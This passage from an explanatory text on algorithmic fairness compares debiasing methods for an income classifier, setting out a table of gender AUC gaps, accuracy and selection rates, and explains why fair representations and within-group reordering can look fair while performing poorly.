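| AUC, women | 0.811 | 0.501 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| AUC, men | 0.826 | 0.508 | 0.843 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Gap in share selected | 0.260 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 0.139 | 0.000 | 0.274 | 0.368 |
| Share selected | 24.7% | 0.5% | 16.1% | 16.7% |

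The fair-representations method does best in the table on the gaps, but it does so by ranking people within each gender almost at random and selecting hardly anyone, although 24% of people in the data had a high income. It cut the AUC gap from 0.015 to 0.007 and almost eliminated the other two. Its accuracy looks respectable only because predicting a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time.

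The overall AUC was 0.623, above the 0.5 expected by chance, but a model that ranks at random within each gender can reach that figure only by tending to rank one gender above the other. Such a ranking contains information about gender, which the method was meant to remove.

Adversarial debiasing reduced the AUC gap to 0.009 by raising both groups' AUCs, with a larger increase for women. Readers can distinguish this result from the previous one only by comparing each group's AUC before and after the change.

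Goethals and colleagues also question methods that reorder people within a group. They prove that reordering makes sense only if the data are biased within the group, for example against some women relative to other women. If the bias is only between groups, a separate cutoff for each group is enough to reach the best fair decisions, and reordering people within a group needlessly changes who gets selected.
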